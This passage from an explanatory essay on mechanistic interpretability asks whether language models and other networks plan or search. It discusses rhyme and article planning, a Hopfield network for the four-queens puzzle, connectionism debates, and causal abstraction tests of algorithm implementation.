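where $z$ holds the activations of 163,840 features, most of them zero, and $\tilde{h}'$ approximates the MLP's output. Because each feature contributes its own vector to the output, researchers can trace how one feature activates another. In the example, features for accounting activate features that promote the word "accountant". These in turn activate features that promote "an".

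The researchers then intervened on the planning features, which they identified automatically as features that were active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded strongly to it. When the correct article was "an", setting these features to zero in models that had answered correctly lowered its probability, and multiplying them by five in models that had failed greatly raised it. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is the model's default and the planned word matters only when the default is wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve the results.

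Boosting also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have the mechanism in a weaker form. When they failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for "accountant" might itself point slightly towards "an", with a general mechanism for articles doing the rest. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions while freezing all other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Setting the planning features to zero then did less damage than before, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. The planned word must therefore work largely through the features in between, such as those that promote "an".

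Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to address the possibility that the model might be treating "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, and so has nothing to plan. In this task, a model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The results were similar, even though "is 1" is much less likely to be a unit. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct, while the smaller models could do the arithmetic but wrote things like "there are 1 dog". A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", was mostly a failure. The models had few planning features for it, and changing those features made little difference.

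### Do the words in between prepare the rhyme?

An article comes right before its noun, but a rhyme may be eight or more words away. To test planning over this distance, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had the five Qwen-3 models continue them. The largest produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

The model writes most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then direct attention back to the end of the first line. This attention brings over features for the rhyming sound, which select the last word. In one couplet, the first line ends with "stayed" and the model's second line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

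The researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from a different couplet. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they were planning forward. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the line written under this influence and the model's original line. They then had the model complete each line while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing it, but it did so equally often for both lines. Without the push, the model completed even the altered line with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases.

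The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. A feature for "night", for instance, was active before a model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features while a model was continuing a children's story, it sometimes added a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the largest model, only 10% of continuations contained the word, adapted to it and were coherent.

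Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They made steering vectors from the difference between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another. Adding such a vector to the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in the second line and often the words before it. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

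To measure preparation, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. For steered lines, the models chose the new rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

The disagreement probably comes partly from what the tests measure. The word "light" is easy to predict after "bathed in a golden", but a model could have chosen it only three or four words earlier. Refilling the last word detects preparation anywhere in the line, including the local kind that Hanna and Ameisen found, so it doesn't show that the model had a plan when it began the line. Steering the last word of the first line doesn't show this either, because a model that used that word only when it reached the rhyme would respond to the same change.

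The line break is a better place to look, since it has no sound of its own. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied it in 14 models from three families. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in many of them, and better in larger ones. The researchers then copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how often the model adopted that rhyme:

| New rhyme adopted (%) | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
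|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used what it had stored at the line break. In each of the other 13 models, replacing the information there redirected the rhyme in at most 7% of cases. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word has the most influence in the early layers, and the line break has the most from around layer 30. The researchers traced this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only the information these heads carry from the rhyme word to the line break redirected the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the most effective layer.

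These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, but steering at the line break showed the same pattern with far more data. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and in a model Ma and Rui did not test, Gemma2 9B. The result concerns only forward planning, because the prompts already included the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers scored only the rhyme.

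Most of these models would gain little from storing the rhyme separately, because the first line is still in the prompt. They can retrieve the rhyme from there when it is needed, much as the transformers trained on depth-first search retrieve an unexplored branch from the list of edges.

### Setting the results beside GPS

None of these experiments tested for means-ends analysis, so this comparison is an interpretation rather than one of their findings. In GPS's terms, the text so far is the current object, writing a token is an operator, and the planned word is the goal.

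The goal is the part of means-ends analysis that most closely matches how language models plan words ahead. Haiku writes a different line when researchers suppress its planned word "rabbit", and Qwen-3 14B writes "an" because it plans to write "accountant" next. The Sokoban network similarly extends paths backwards from its targets. But a planned word specifies much less than a goal in the General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS has the complete target expression and can check whether it has finished, whereas "rabbit" determines one word and leaves the rest of the line open.

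A language model can also change its goal, the planned word, to fit text already written, whereas GPS keeps its goal fixed and changes the current object. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb "is" where the answer required "are", the largest models tended to write "1", a wrong number that agreed with the verb.

No study has found a language model computing the difference between its text so far and a goal. Such a difference would depend on both the planned word and the text so far, and would disappear once the text met that goal. To choose "an" before "accountant", a model has to recognize that an article is due and that "accountant" begins with a vowel sound, but it doesn't have to compare the sentence with a desired one.

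The features that detect an approaching line ending come a little closer to means-ends analysis, because they track progress through the line and trigger the rhyme at the right time. When Hanna and Ameisen kept these features strongly active, models sometimes went on rhyming after they had already produced a rhyme, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". If the model were rhyming to remove a difference, it should have stopped after the first rhyme. But the intervention may have overridden a check that normally switches the features off, so this is only weak evidence that no such check exists.

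Without a difference, there is also no evidence that the models choose an operator to reduce it. They instead link a planned word to its preparation, such as "rabbit" to a comparison or "accountant" to "an". One could read these links as a table of connections indexed by goals. GPS gains generality by indexing its table by differences. In the logic problem, it uses the same entry for position to find an operator for swapping the two sides of the whole expression and later for swapping $P$ and $Q$ inside it.

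The models reuse some mechanisms too, since many nouns can activate the features for "an". But Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan one common task at a time. Maar and colleagues also found that the attention heads that carry information about rhymes contribute little when a model plans the answer to a question.

Subgoals are the hardest part to judge. One could describe "an" as a subgoal, because "accountant" cannot properly follow until the article is in place, just as Large cannot sail until the boat is back. The experiment that froze the other features also shows that something between the planned word and the article matters. But this is only one intermediate step. When an operator doesn't apply, GPS sets a new goal, which can require operators and subgoals of its own, and then returns to the original operator. Nobody has shown a language model doing this within its activations.

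The sorting program studied by Nainani and colleagues would be a good test for means-ends analysis. The index 1 has to appear inside a sorting rule, and the rule has to follow a comma. If the model works backwards through these requirements, it should represent both the rule and the index before it writes the comma. Suppressing only the representation of the rule should then remove the comma but leave the representation of the index intact. In the existing experiment, the comma disappeared when the index was suppressed, which would also happen if the model had just learned to link the index to the comma.

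## What do criteria that require explicit parts miss?

The most direct way to apply the classical definitions to a network is to look inside it for states, operators and a frontier, and to conclude that it doesn't search if they aren't found. This test gives a false negative when a network searches without those parts or has them in a form nobody thought to look for.

One example is the puzzle of placing four queens on a 4-by-4 board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. With one queen in each column, there are $4^4 = 256$ arrangements, and two of them are solutions. Listed by each queen's row from left to right, the solutions are 2-4-1-3 and its mirror image, 3-1-4-2. Freeman (1993) notes in *A Neural Network Solution to the n-Queens Problem* that AI courses often use the general version of this puzzle to teach backtracking. A backtracking program places one queen at a time and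 undoes its latest choice when it gets stuck. It has all the classical parts, but the puzzle can be solved without most of them.

### Searching a smaller space

NicholasKees and janus measure the work of a search in bits. Picking one item out of $2^N$ takes $N$ bits, and they ask where those bits come from. A program that could put queens on any set of the 16 squares would have $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possibilities, and narrowing these down to the two solutions would take 15 bits. Allowing only one queen per column leaves 256 arrangements, which supplies 8 of the 15 bits before the program has tested anything. Requiring different rows as well leaves 24 arrangements and supplies another 3.4 bits, so only 3.6 bits remain for the search itself.

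Chess masters seem to gain a similar advantage from experience. They remember a common formation of pawns as one unit, which helps them memorize positions from real games but not random ones. Their units must therefore leave out most of the ways pieces could be arranged. Other chess concepts don't specify where the pieces are. In a pin, for example, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it, and this can happen almost anywhere on the board.

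A network could consider pinning a knight and then attacking it again without representing any of the resulting boards, so a probe for future boards would find nothing. NicholasKees and janus also expect compressed items to be harder to recognize, because compression removes the regularities that distinguish a signal from noise. The Sokoban network is a milder case because it stores arrows on squares instead of whole boards. Researchers found its plans because they had guessed this format.

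A network that moves from one compressed description to another still has states and operators in Newell and Simon's sense, though a programmer would have chosen different ones.

### Searching over constraints

A solver can also work on the conditions that a solution has to meet. Suppose it puts a queen in row 2 of the first column and lists the rows that are still safe in the others:

| | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
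|---|---|---|---|
| After placing the first queen | 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| After using the list for column 2 | 4 | 1 | 1, 3 |
| After using the list for column 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The first set of lists covers six arrangements, but the solver never writes out any of them. Column 2 has only one safe row, and a queen there rules out rows in columns 3 and 4. Column 3 then has only one safe row too, and a queen there leaves one safe row in column 4. The solver's operators delete rows from lists, and the first complete arrangement the solver represents is the answer.

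NicholasKees and janus think people often search this way when there are too many solutions to consider directly. A chess player may look for threats, because any successful plan has to deal with them. Someone planning a long trip knows they will probably have to book a flight and get to the airport, whatever the destination. Constraints like these are useful for many goals, so a general-purpose search process would benefit from finding them.

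An experimenter who looked only for candidate solutions would miss this kind of search. Transformers may be less likely to abandon candidate solutions, because the logit lens often shows an early guess that later layers refine. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a transformer might alternate between using a guess to find constraints and using the constraints to improve the guess. This is speculation, but it would explain how a network could contain recognizable candidates while most of the search took place elsewhere.

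### Adjusting every queen at once

A solver can also do without separate steps. Give each of the 16 squares a unit whose activation $a_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and let units on squares that attack each other inhibit each other. All units update at the same time:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + 0.1\Bigl(0.5 - \sum_{j \text{ attacks } i} a_j\Bigr)$$

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The 0.5 is a constant push towards placing a queen, and the sum is the inhibition from attacking squares. This is a simple kind of Hopfield network, in which units influence each other through two-way connections until their values stop changing.

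Suppose every unit starts at 0.1, except that the squares of 2-4-1-3 start at 0.101 and those of 3-1-4-2 at 0.099. The activations then develop as follows:

| Updates | Four centre squares | Four corners | Squares of 2-4-1-3 | Squares of 3-1-4-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.123 | 0.066 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0 |
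| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.391 | 0 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The centre squares drop out first because 11 other squares attack each one, compared with 9 for every other square. After that, the competition is mainly between the two solutions. Each square of one solution attacks all four squares of the other, so the solutions compete as groups, and the gap between them grows by 40% with every update until one group reaches zero. The network solves the puzzle in 31 updates without going through a list of arrangements.

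It can also get stuck. Suppose the starting activations strongly favour queens in rows 1, 4 and 2 of the first three columns, and the network settles there. Every square in the fourth column is now under attack, so its unit receives at least 1 unit of inhibition against a push of only 0.5. The reason it can't recover is clearest from the quantity that the updates reduce:

$$E = \sum_{\text{attacking pairs}} a_i a_j \;-\; 0.5\sum_i a_i$$

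A solution has $E = -2$, and the three stuck queens have $E = -1.5$. To reach a solution, the network would have to weaken one of these queens, which would raise $E$ at first. A backtracking program would remove a queen and try another square.

Researchers have tried to fix this weakness. Shagrir (1992), in *A Neural Net with Self-Inhibiting Units for the N-Queens Problem*, explains why standard Hopfield networks fail on the puzzle and lets each unit inhibit itself as well. Shagrir proves that the modified network never settles in a state like the one with three queens, but settles once it reaches a solution. Waqas and Bhatti, in *Optimization of N + 1 Queens Problem Using Discrete Neural Network*, report that their network finds an optimal solution about 90% of the time on a harder version with an extra queen and a pawn that blocks attacks.

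The 16-unit network has some items on the classical checklist only in a loose sense:

| Checklist item | In the 16-unit network |
|---|---|
| Discrete states | Only once it has settled; before that, squares are partly occupied |
| Applicable operators | No separate moves; every unit changes at once |
| Transition model | None; the connections encode conflicts, not the results of moves |
| Goal test or evaluation | No unit stores $E$, but each unit responds to its own effect on $E$ |
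| Frontier or tree | None; alternatives stay partly active until inhibition removes them |
| Control rule | The same update for every unit |

This network would fail a criterion that requires explicit states, operators and a frontier. Yet it compares alternatives and keeps the ones that fit together best. It is close to hill climbing, which textbooks count as search, except that it changes all the queens at once. So it seems wrong to reject the network just because it lacks the usual parts.

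This hand-built example shows that a network can work this way, but not that training tends to produce such networks. The best evidence that training produces something similar comes from the Sokoban network, where two directions on the same square suppress each other until one dominates. The graph networks also keep several alternatives active in their superposed frontiers, although they extend paths step by step.

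### When the probe looks for the wrong format

Even if a network has explicit candidates, a probe may fail to read them. Suppose two units, $p$ and $q$, together record whether a network is considering a certain move. It is considering the move when exactly one of them is active. A linear probe computes $w_1 p + w_2 q + c$ and answers yes if the result is positive. To be right in both "yes" cases, it needs

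$$w_1 + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 + c > 0,$$

so $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$ must be positive. To be right in both "no" cases, it needs $c$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c$ to be negative, which makes the same sum negative. No linear probe can do both, and the best it can manage is three cases out of four. The network's next layers can still use the information, because an MLP can compute "exactly one" with two hidden units.

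If a linear probe fails to find information in a network, that rules out only linear storage. A more powerful probe could decode information stored nonlinearly, but it might also compute an answer that the network never uses.

In the Sokoban network, for example, a probe for the value of each plan failed because the network has no overall score for each route. It compares routes by their strengths on a single square, so the probe would have failed however well the network compared them.

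The opposite error is also possible with the 16-unit network. A decoder that picks the most active square in each column would output 2-4-1-3 before the first update, indicating a finished plan when the network had only a slight initial bias.

NicholasKees and janus suggest collecting many observations at once when researchers don't know which format to test. The later Sokoban study did something similar by inspecting every channel, but this is much harder in a large language model.

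### Smolensky against Fodor and Pylyshyn

Cognitive scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s about whether neural networks could explain human thought, an approach they called connectionism. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that a concept in such a network is a pattern of activity over many units, and that the network's exact laws apply to the units. A description in terms of concepts and rules can still be useful, but it will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true. Smolensky compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics.

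One of Smolensky's examples, developed with Riley, is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. Others represent combinations that the laws of physics allow. The question fixes some of the units, and the rest change hundreds of times as the network settles. At a coarser level, groups of units settle on parts of the answer one after another, in nearly the same order as a program that applies rules would. But the network's knowledge of Ohm's law is spread over many of the units that represent permitted combinations of current, voltage and resistance, rather than held in a separate rule.

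Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always answers correctly, as if it followed the laws exactly. If the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many laws as it can and violates the rest. A researcher who tested it only on ordinary questions might conclude that it applies explicit rules, and only unusual questions would reveal the mistake. Smolensky and Riley built the knowledge into the network, so this example too shows what is possible, not what networks learn.

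Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that thought needs structured symbols. A classical machine can turn "P and Q" into "P" for any P and Q, because the expression for "P and Q" contains the expression for "P" as a part. In a simple network, one node might stand for "A and B" and activate another node that stands for "A". The first node's label contains the second's, but the network would work the same way without the labels. Someone would have to build or train a separate connection for "C and D".

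Their main evidence was systematicity. For example, people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts have the same parts in different positions, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured item. Classical search operators are systematic in the same way, since a rule for moving a knight applies on every board where its conditions hold. Leela's attention head L12H12 is less systematic because it depends on a particular pattern of captures, though it responds to that pattern in many positions.

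Treating a thought as a set of features does not solve the problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a set that contains "John as lover", "loves" and "Mary as loved". If we add the features for Bill hating Sally, we need some way to record who loves whom and who hates whom. The 16-unit network has the same difficulty. After ten updates, two squares in every column belong to a solution, and choosing one per column gives 16 arrangements. The list of active squares does not show which four belong together. That information is in the connections, and it appears in the activity only once the network settles.

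Smolensky replied that the objection works against networks with one unit per concept, but not against distributed representations, which do have parts. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a remainder that represents coffee, or at least coffee in a cup, with features such as "hot liquid" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Coffee in a can would leave a somewhat different remainder. The network can treat the two remainders alike because of what they have in common, much as a symbolic program treats two copies of one symbol alike. Researchers who make steering vectors by subtracting average activations rely on a similar idea.

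Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't count features as parts of a symbol. Having a handle may be part of what it means to be a cup, but it isn't part of the symbol for a cup in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". They agreed that a network could contain structured symbols and rules that respond to their structure, but said it would then merely implement a classical machine, and the classical description would still be the correct account of its cognition. Smolensky answered that an implementation has to match the classical description exactly, whereas the networks in question match it only roughly.

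Later writers disputed this choice between unstructured association and mere implementation, for example in *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994). In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out that connectionists had repeatedly built networks with structured representations, so the main disagreement could not be about whether structure existed.

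Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a classical machine doesn't need explicit rules, which may be the most useful point in their paper for interpreting trained networks. Its whole program can be built into the hardware, but the data it works on must be explicit. By this standard, the Sokoban network is judged by whether its activations contain structured states that the weights respond to, so it doesn't matter that nobody can find a separate operator in the weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn also excluded systems whose behaviour comes from minimizing energy without regard to the structure of symbols, which rules out the 16-unit network.

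The dispute does not rule out networks that are partly classical. Researchers can measure how closely a network follows a symbolic description, and the match can vary with the input. Judging from Smolensky's circuit network, they should include inputs where the rules conflict or time is short, because both sides would predict a close match on ordinary inputs.

### What we lose without the explicit parts

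A looser criterion would accept the 16-unit network, but we would then learn less from finding that a network searches. The classical guarantees depend on explicit parts, such as a frontier that keeps every unexplored alternative. For example, the puzzle of placing three queens on a 3-by-3 board has no solution. A backtracking program rules out every placement and reports failure. The settling network stops with two queens on the board, but it can also stop with three on the larger board, where a solution with four exists. Its final state therefore doesn't show whether the puzzle is impossible or the network is stuck.

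The goal also becomes harder to find. In A*, the goal is an input that the heuristic uses to estimate distances, and in Monte Carlo tree search, a separate function gives the value of an outcome. Both algorithms are retargetable, meaning that someone can change the goal without changing the rest of the search. NicholasKees and janus expect any general-purpose search to have this property, because a goal built into the procedure could not vary from problem to problem. Even a network trained for one goal might need retargetable search if it breaks problems into subproblems with their own goals.

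In the 16-unit network, the goal is spread over the 76 connections between attacking squares. To change the queens into rooks, which don't attack diagonally, we would have to remove 28 of those connections. In a backtracking program, we would only have to change the function that tests for attacks. We know which connections to remove because we designed the network. In a trained network, the weights that encode the goal might also serve other functions.

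John McCarthy made a related objection in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*. He granted that connectionist systems can cope with partial conclusions, but wrote that they did nothing for elaboration tolerance, the ability to take account of a new fact without being redesigned. The presence of a pawn in Waqas and Bhatti's puzzle is such a fact. A program can check whether a pawn stands between two queens, but the 16-unit network would need new connections for every square the pawn might occupy.

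Some goals are still easy to change. If we hold the unit for row 3 of the first column at 1, the network has to search for a solution that includes that square. We can use the circuit network to answer many questions about one circuit by fixing different units for each question. Both networks can take a new question as input, but not a new set of rules. So we may still be able to redirect a network even if we can't find a separate goal in it, though we'll have a harder time knowing what else would change.

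Finally, explicit parts let researchers predict how effort grows with difficulty. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the absolute speed of a process was little evidence of its algorithm, because speed depends on the hardware, but that differences in speed between inputs could be used to tell algorithms apart. A program that lists arrangements one by one has 256 to list for four queens and about 16.8 million for eight. The settling network grows from 16 units to 64, but the size of the puzzle alone isn't enough to predict how many updates the network will need.

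The network is slow when the alternatives are closely matched, even if there are only two of them. The gap between the two solutions grows by 40% per update, so if the initial gap is one-tenth as large, the network needs about seven more updates to decide. Researchers could look for this pattern in the Sokoban network, whose thinking time did not correlate with the number of nodes that A* expands. They could compare levels where two routes are almost equally strong with levels of similar size where one route clearly leads. If the network works by settling, it should think longer on the closely matched levels, whereas a criterion that requires only that the network somehow finds good solutions makes no prediction about them.

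## What stops a looser criterion from counting everything as search?

A criterion for search that doesn't require explicit parts still has to exclude some systems, or meeting it means nothing. As we saw, image classifiers would qualify if search only meant narrowing many possibilities down to a good one. The stricter-sounding requirement that a search algorithm correctly describe what happens inside a system would still admit a rock, given enough freedom in matching the algorithm to the system.

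### A rock that runs breadth-first search

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through it step by step. It concerns finite-state automata, machines with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Breadth-first search on the six-node graph from the earlier sections fits this description if each state is the content of the frontier:

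$$\{S\} \to \{A,B\} \to \{B,C\} \to \{C,D\} \to \{D\} \to \{G\} \to \varnothing$$

From 12:00 to 12:07, radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical condition never repeats. We can label every condition it passes through in the first minute $\{S\}$, every condition in the second minute $\{A,B\}$, and so on. Under these labels, the rock goes through all seven states of the search in the right order.

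Putnam's example was a machine that alternates between two states, with one label for the odd minutes and another for the even minutes. The construction works for any rock and any machine, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system runs every finite automaton. According to Shagrir, the philosopher John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

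Chalmers replied that the labels fit only one run. To run an automaton, a system must also behave correctly in states it could have entered but didn't. If someone had heated the rock at 12:03, it might never have reached the condition labelled $\{D\}$. A search that started at B would begin with the frontier $\{B\}$, but no state of the rock is labelled $\{B\}$.

This reply excludes the rock, but Chalmers found that it doesn't exclude slightly more complicated objects. One example is a system with a clock, which always runs through the same sequence, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting state, and the clock can count the steps from there, so the system runs every automaton that takes no input.

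Adding inputs to the criterion does not fully solve the problem. If a system keeps a record of all its inputs, someone can label each possible record with the state an automaton would have reached after those inputs. If the system also has a dial, it counts as running every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In Chalmers's example, one machine tests whether numbers are prime but outputs zero whatever it finds. A device that always outputs zero would also count as running this test if it had a dial and kept a record of its inputs. With the same additions, a program that looks up chess moves in a complete table would count as running a tree search.

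Chalmers's solution was to describe a computation by a list of components instead of a single overall state. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the parts must be able to vary independently. For breadth-first search, each node could have a component that records whether the node is on the frontier. Removing node B from the frontier while leaving C there should then make the system miss the route through B. A bare record of inputs has no parts that correspond to these components.

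*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system goes through the same sequence of states, over a limited time, as an automaton running a program. This matters for Bishop's question of whether psychological states could be states of a computer. It is less of a problem for interpreting networks, because researchers want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, and they can't learn that from one recorded sequence.

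### Matching interventions

Interpretability researchers now have a more exact version of Chalmers's requirement, called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. They treat both the network $\mathcal{L}$ and the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ as sets of variables, with functions that compute some variables from others. A map $\tau$ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ pairs changes to the network with changes to the algorithm. For every change $i$ that the pairing covers, the two must satisfy

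$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

In words, if we change the network, run it and translate the result, we must get what the algorithm produces after the corresponding change.

Suppose researchers suspect that a network finds paths by value iteration. On the six-node graph, the algorithm calculates that G is 2 steps from B and unreachable from A, so it moves from S to B. On a second graph, where A has an edge straight to G, the distance from A to G is 1. If we copy this 1 into the first run just before the algorithm compares A with B, it moves to A instead. The researchers would therefore look for the activations that hold the distance from A, copy them from a run on the second graph into a run on the first, and check whether the network also moves to A.

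This test, called an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching in which an algorithm specifies the correct result in advance. A table that lists only the best move for each graph would fail the test because it has no distance to copy.

A single match proves little, since the copied activations might just contain a recommendation to go to A. But the algorithm also implies that copying a distance of 5 leaves the choice at B, unless the researchers raise B's distance to 7 as well. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore treats each match as one piece of evidence for the proposed algorithm. Researchers usually report the percentage of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

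Brinkmann and colleagues ran a test of this kind by swapping a head's output between two trees that shared a node. Most of the interventions on the Sokoban and chess networks were looser. The researchers changed part of a network and checked that its behaviour changed sensibly, without a complete algorithm that specified every result.

Networks spread variables over many units, so swapping a few units rarely swaps exactly one variable. To get around this, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes translating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those, and translating back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) finds suitable coordinates through distributed alignment search, which trains the translation until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm requires.

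One test case is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the relation within each pair is the same. The obvious algorithm is to label each pair "same" or "different" and then compare the labels. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of individual units in a trained network matched this algorithm, but that rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal a match.

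In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. An explanation of a chess lookup table as a tree search could be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. But researchers need a mapping between steps and activations to judge whether they closely match, so they still have to decide which mappings to allow.

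### When the mapping does the work

A powerful mapping can supply steps that the system never takes. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, one circuit solves the pairs puzzle by calculating $B_1$ (whether the first pair matches), $B_2$ (whether the second pair matches), and then whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. Another circuit calculates $B_1$ but not $B_2$, and works out the final answer directly from all four objects.

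$B_1$ and the answer together determine $B_2$, which equals $B_1$ if the answer is yes and is the opposite if the answer is no. A mapping that computes $B_2$ this way turns the second circuit into the first. Even the interventions match, although changing one variable may require replacing several functions in the second circuit. Similarly, a mapping could reconstruct a comparison between two moves in a network that never compared them.

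Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between an algorithm and a network can use any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text, and the network must have enough units in a suitable order to hold the algorithm's variables. Every layer must also preserve enough information to identify the input exactly, and must have possible activations that lead to each output.

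The last two assumptions show roughly why the theorem holds. If a layer identifies the input exactly, a mapping can calculate any of the algorithm's variables from that layer, whether or not the network calculates them itself. If the layer can lead to every output, the mapping can translate each swap into activations that produce the required answer. The network's complete information about its input has the same effect as the record of inputs in Chalmers's construction.

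Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it must continue with "Juana". The researchers compared models with 31 to 410 million parameters to a simple algorithm that keeps track of the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a nonlinear mapping could still match them to the algorithm. With random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. On the puzzle with the pairs, the match for a small network with random weights was over 80%.

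A match is therefore weak evidence unless we restrict the mapping. The most common restriction allows only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the largest language model, the scores of linear mappings roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, which makes these mappings look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues admitted that they could not formalize this intuition. The restriction also excludes information that a network stores nonlinearly. For example, Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol's position by the size of a vector and its identity by the direction.

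Researchers can also test the mapping on new inputs. When the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the mapping, the nonlinear mapping scored poorly, which suggests that it had memorized features of particular names. Geiger and colleagues accept a very permissive definition of implementation, under which even the circuit that never calculates $B_2$ may qualify, but argue that a good explanation should predict behaviour in new situations. Its predictions are more likely to hold if the algorithm's variables correspond to parts that the network uses.

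A third precaution is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did with their probe for Leela's third move. If the random network matches just as well, the match probably comes from the mapping rather than from anything the trained network learned.

### Linear mappings can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) showed that a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one mechanism. In the paper's thought experiment, a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject but doesn't use it to choose between "is" and "are".

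We can see how this works with some made-up numbers. Let $g$ be 3 for a woman and −3 for a man, and suppose that later layers ignore it. Let $n$ decide the verb, with a negative value for "is" and a positive one for "are". A sentence about one man then has $g = -3$ and $n = -1$, and a sentence about one woman has $g = 3$ and $n = -1$. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

$$u = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g-n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

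If we copy $u$ from the woman's sentence into the man's and rotate back, $n$ rises from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are" after "the man". The swap has carried a difference in $g$ over to $n$, which never happens when the model runs normally, so the result wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

The researchers found such parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be real.

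The same mistake could happen with search. A network might encode the distance from A to the goal without using it, and have a separate direction that makes it choose A. A trained mapping could link the two, so that the network would appear to choose A because of the distance. One check is to erase the encoded distance and see whether the network's normal choices change. In the verb example, erasing $g$ would change nothing.

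This error is less likely in the Sokoban experiments. Bush and colleagues trained their probes to read the network's plans, not to change its behaviour, and the later study edited the network's own channels without a trained mapping.

### Tests that need no mapping

Researchers can also test for the benefits that search gives a system, as Guez and colleagues did when they gave the Sokoban network extra computation time. These tests don't require mapping an algorithm onto activations, but a system can pass any of them without searching.

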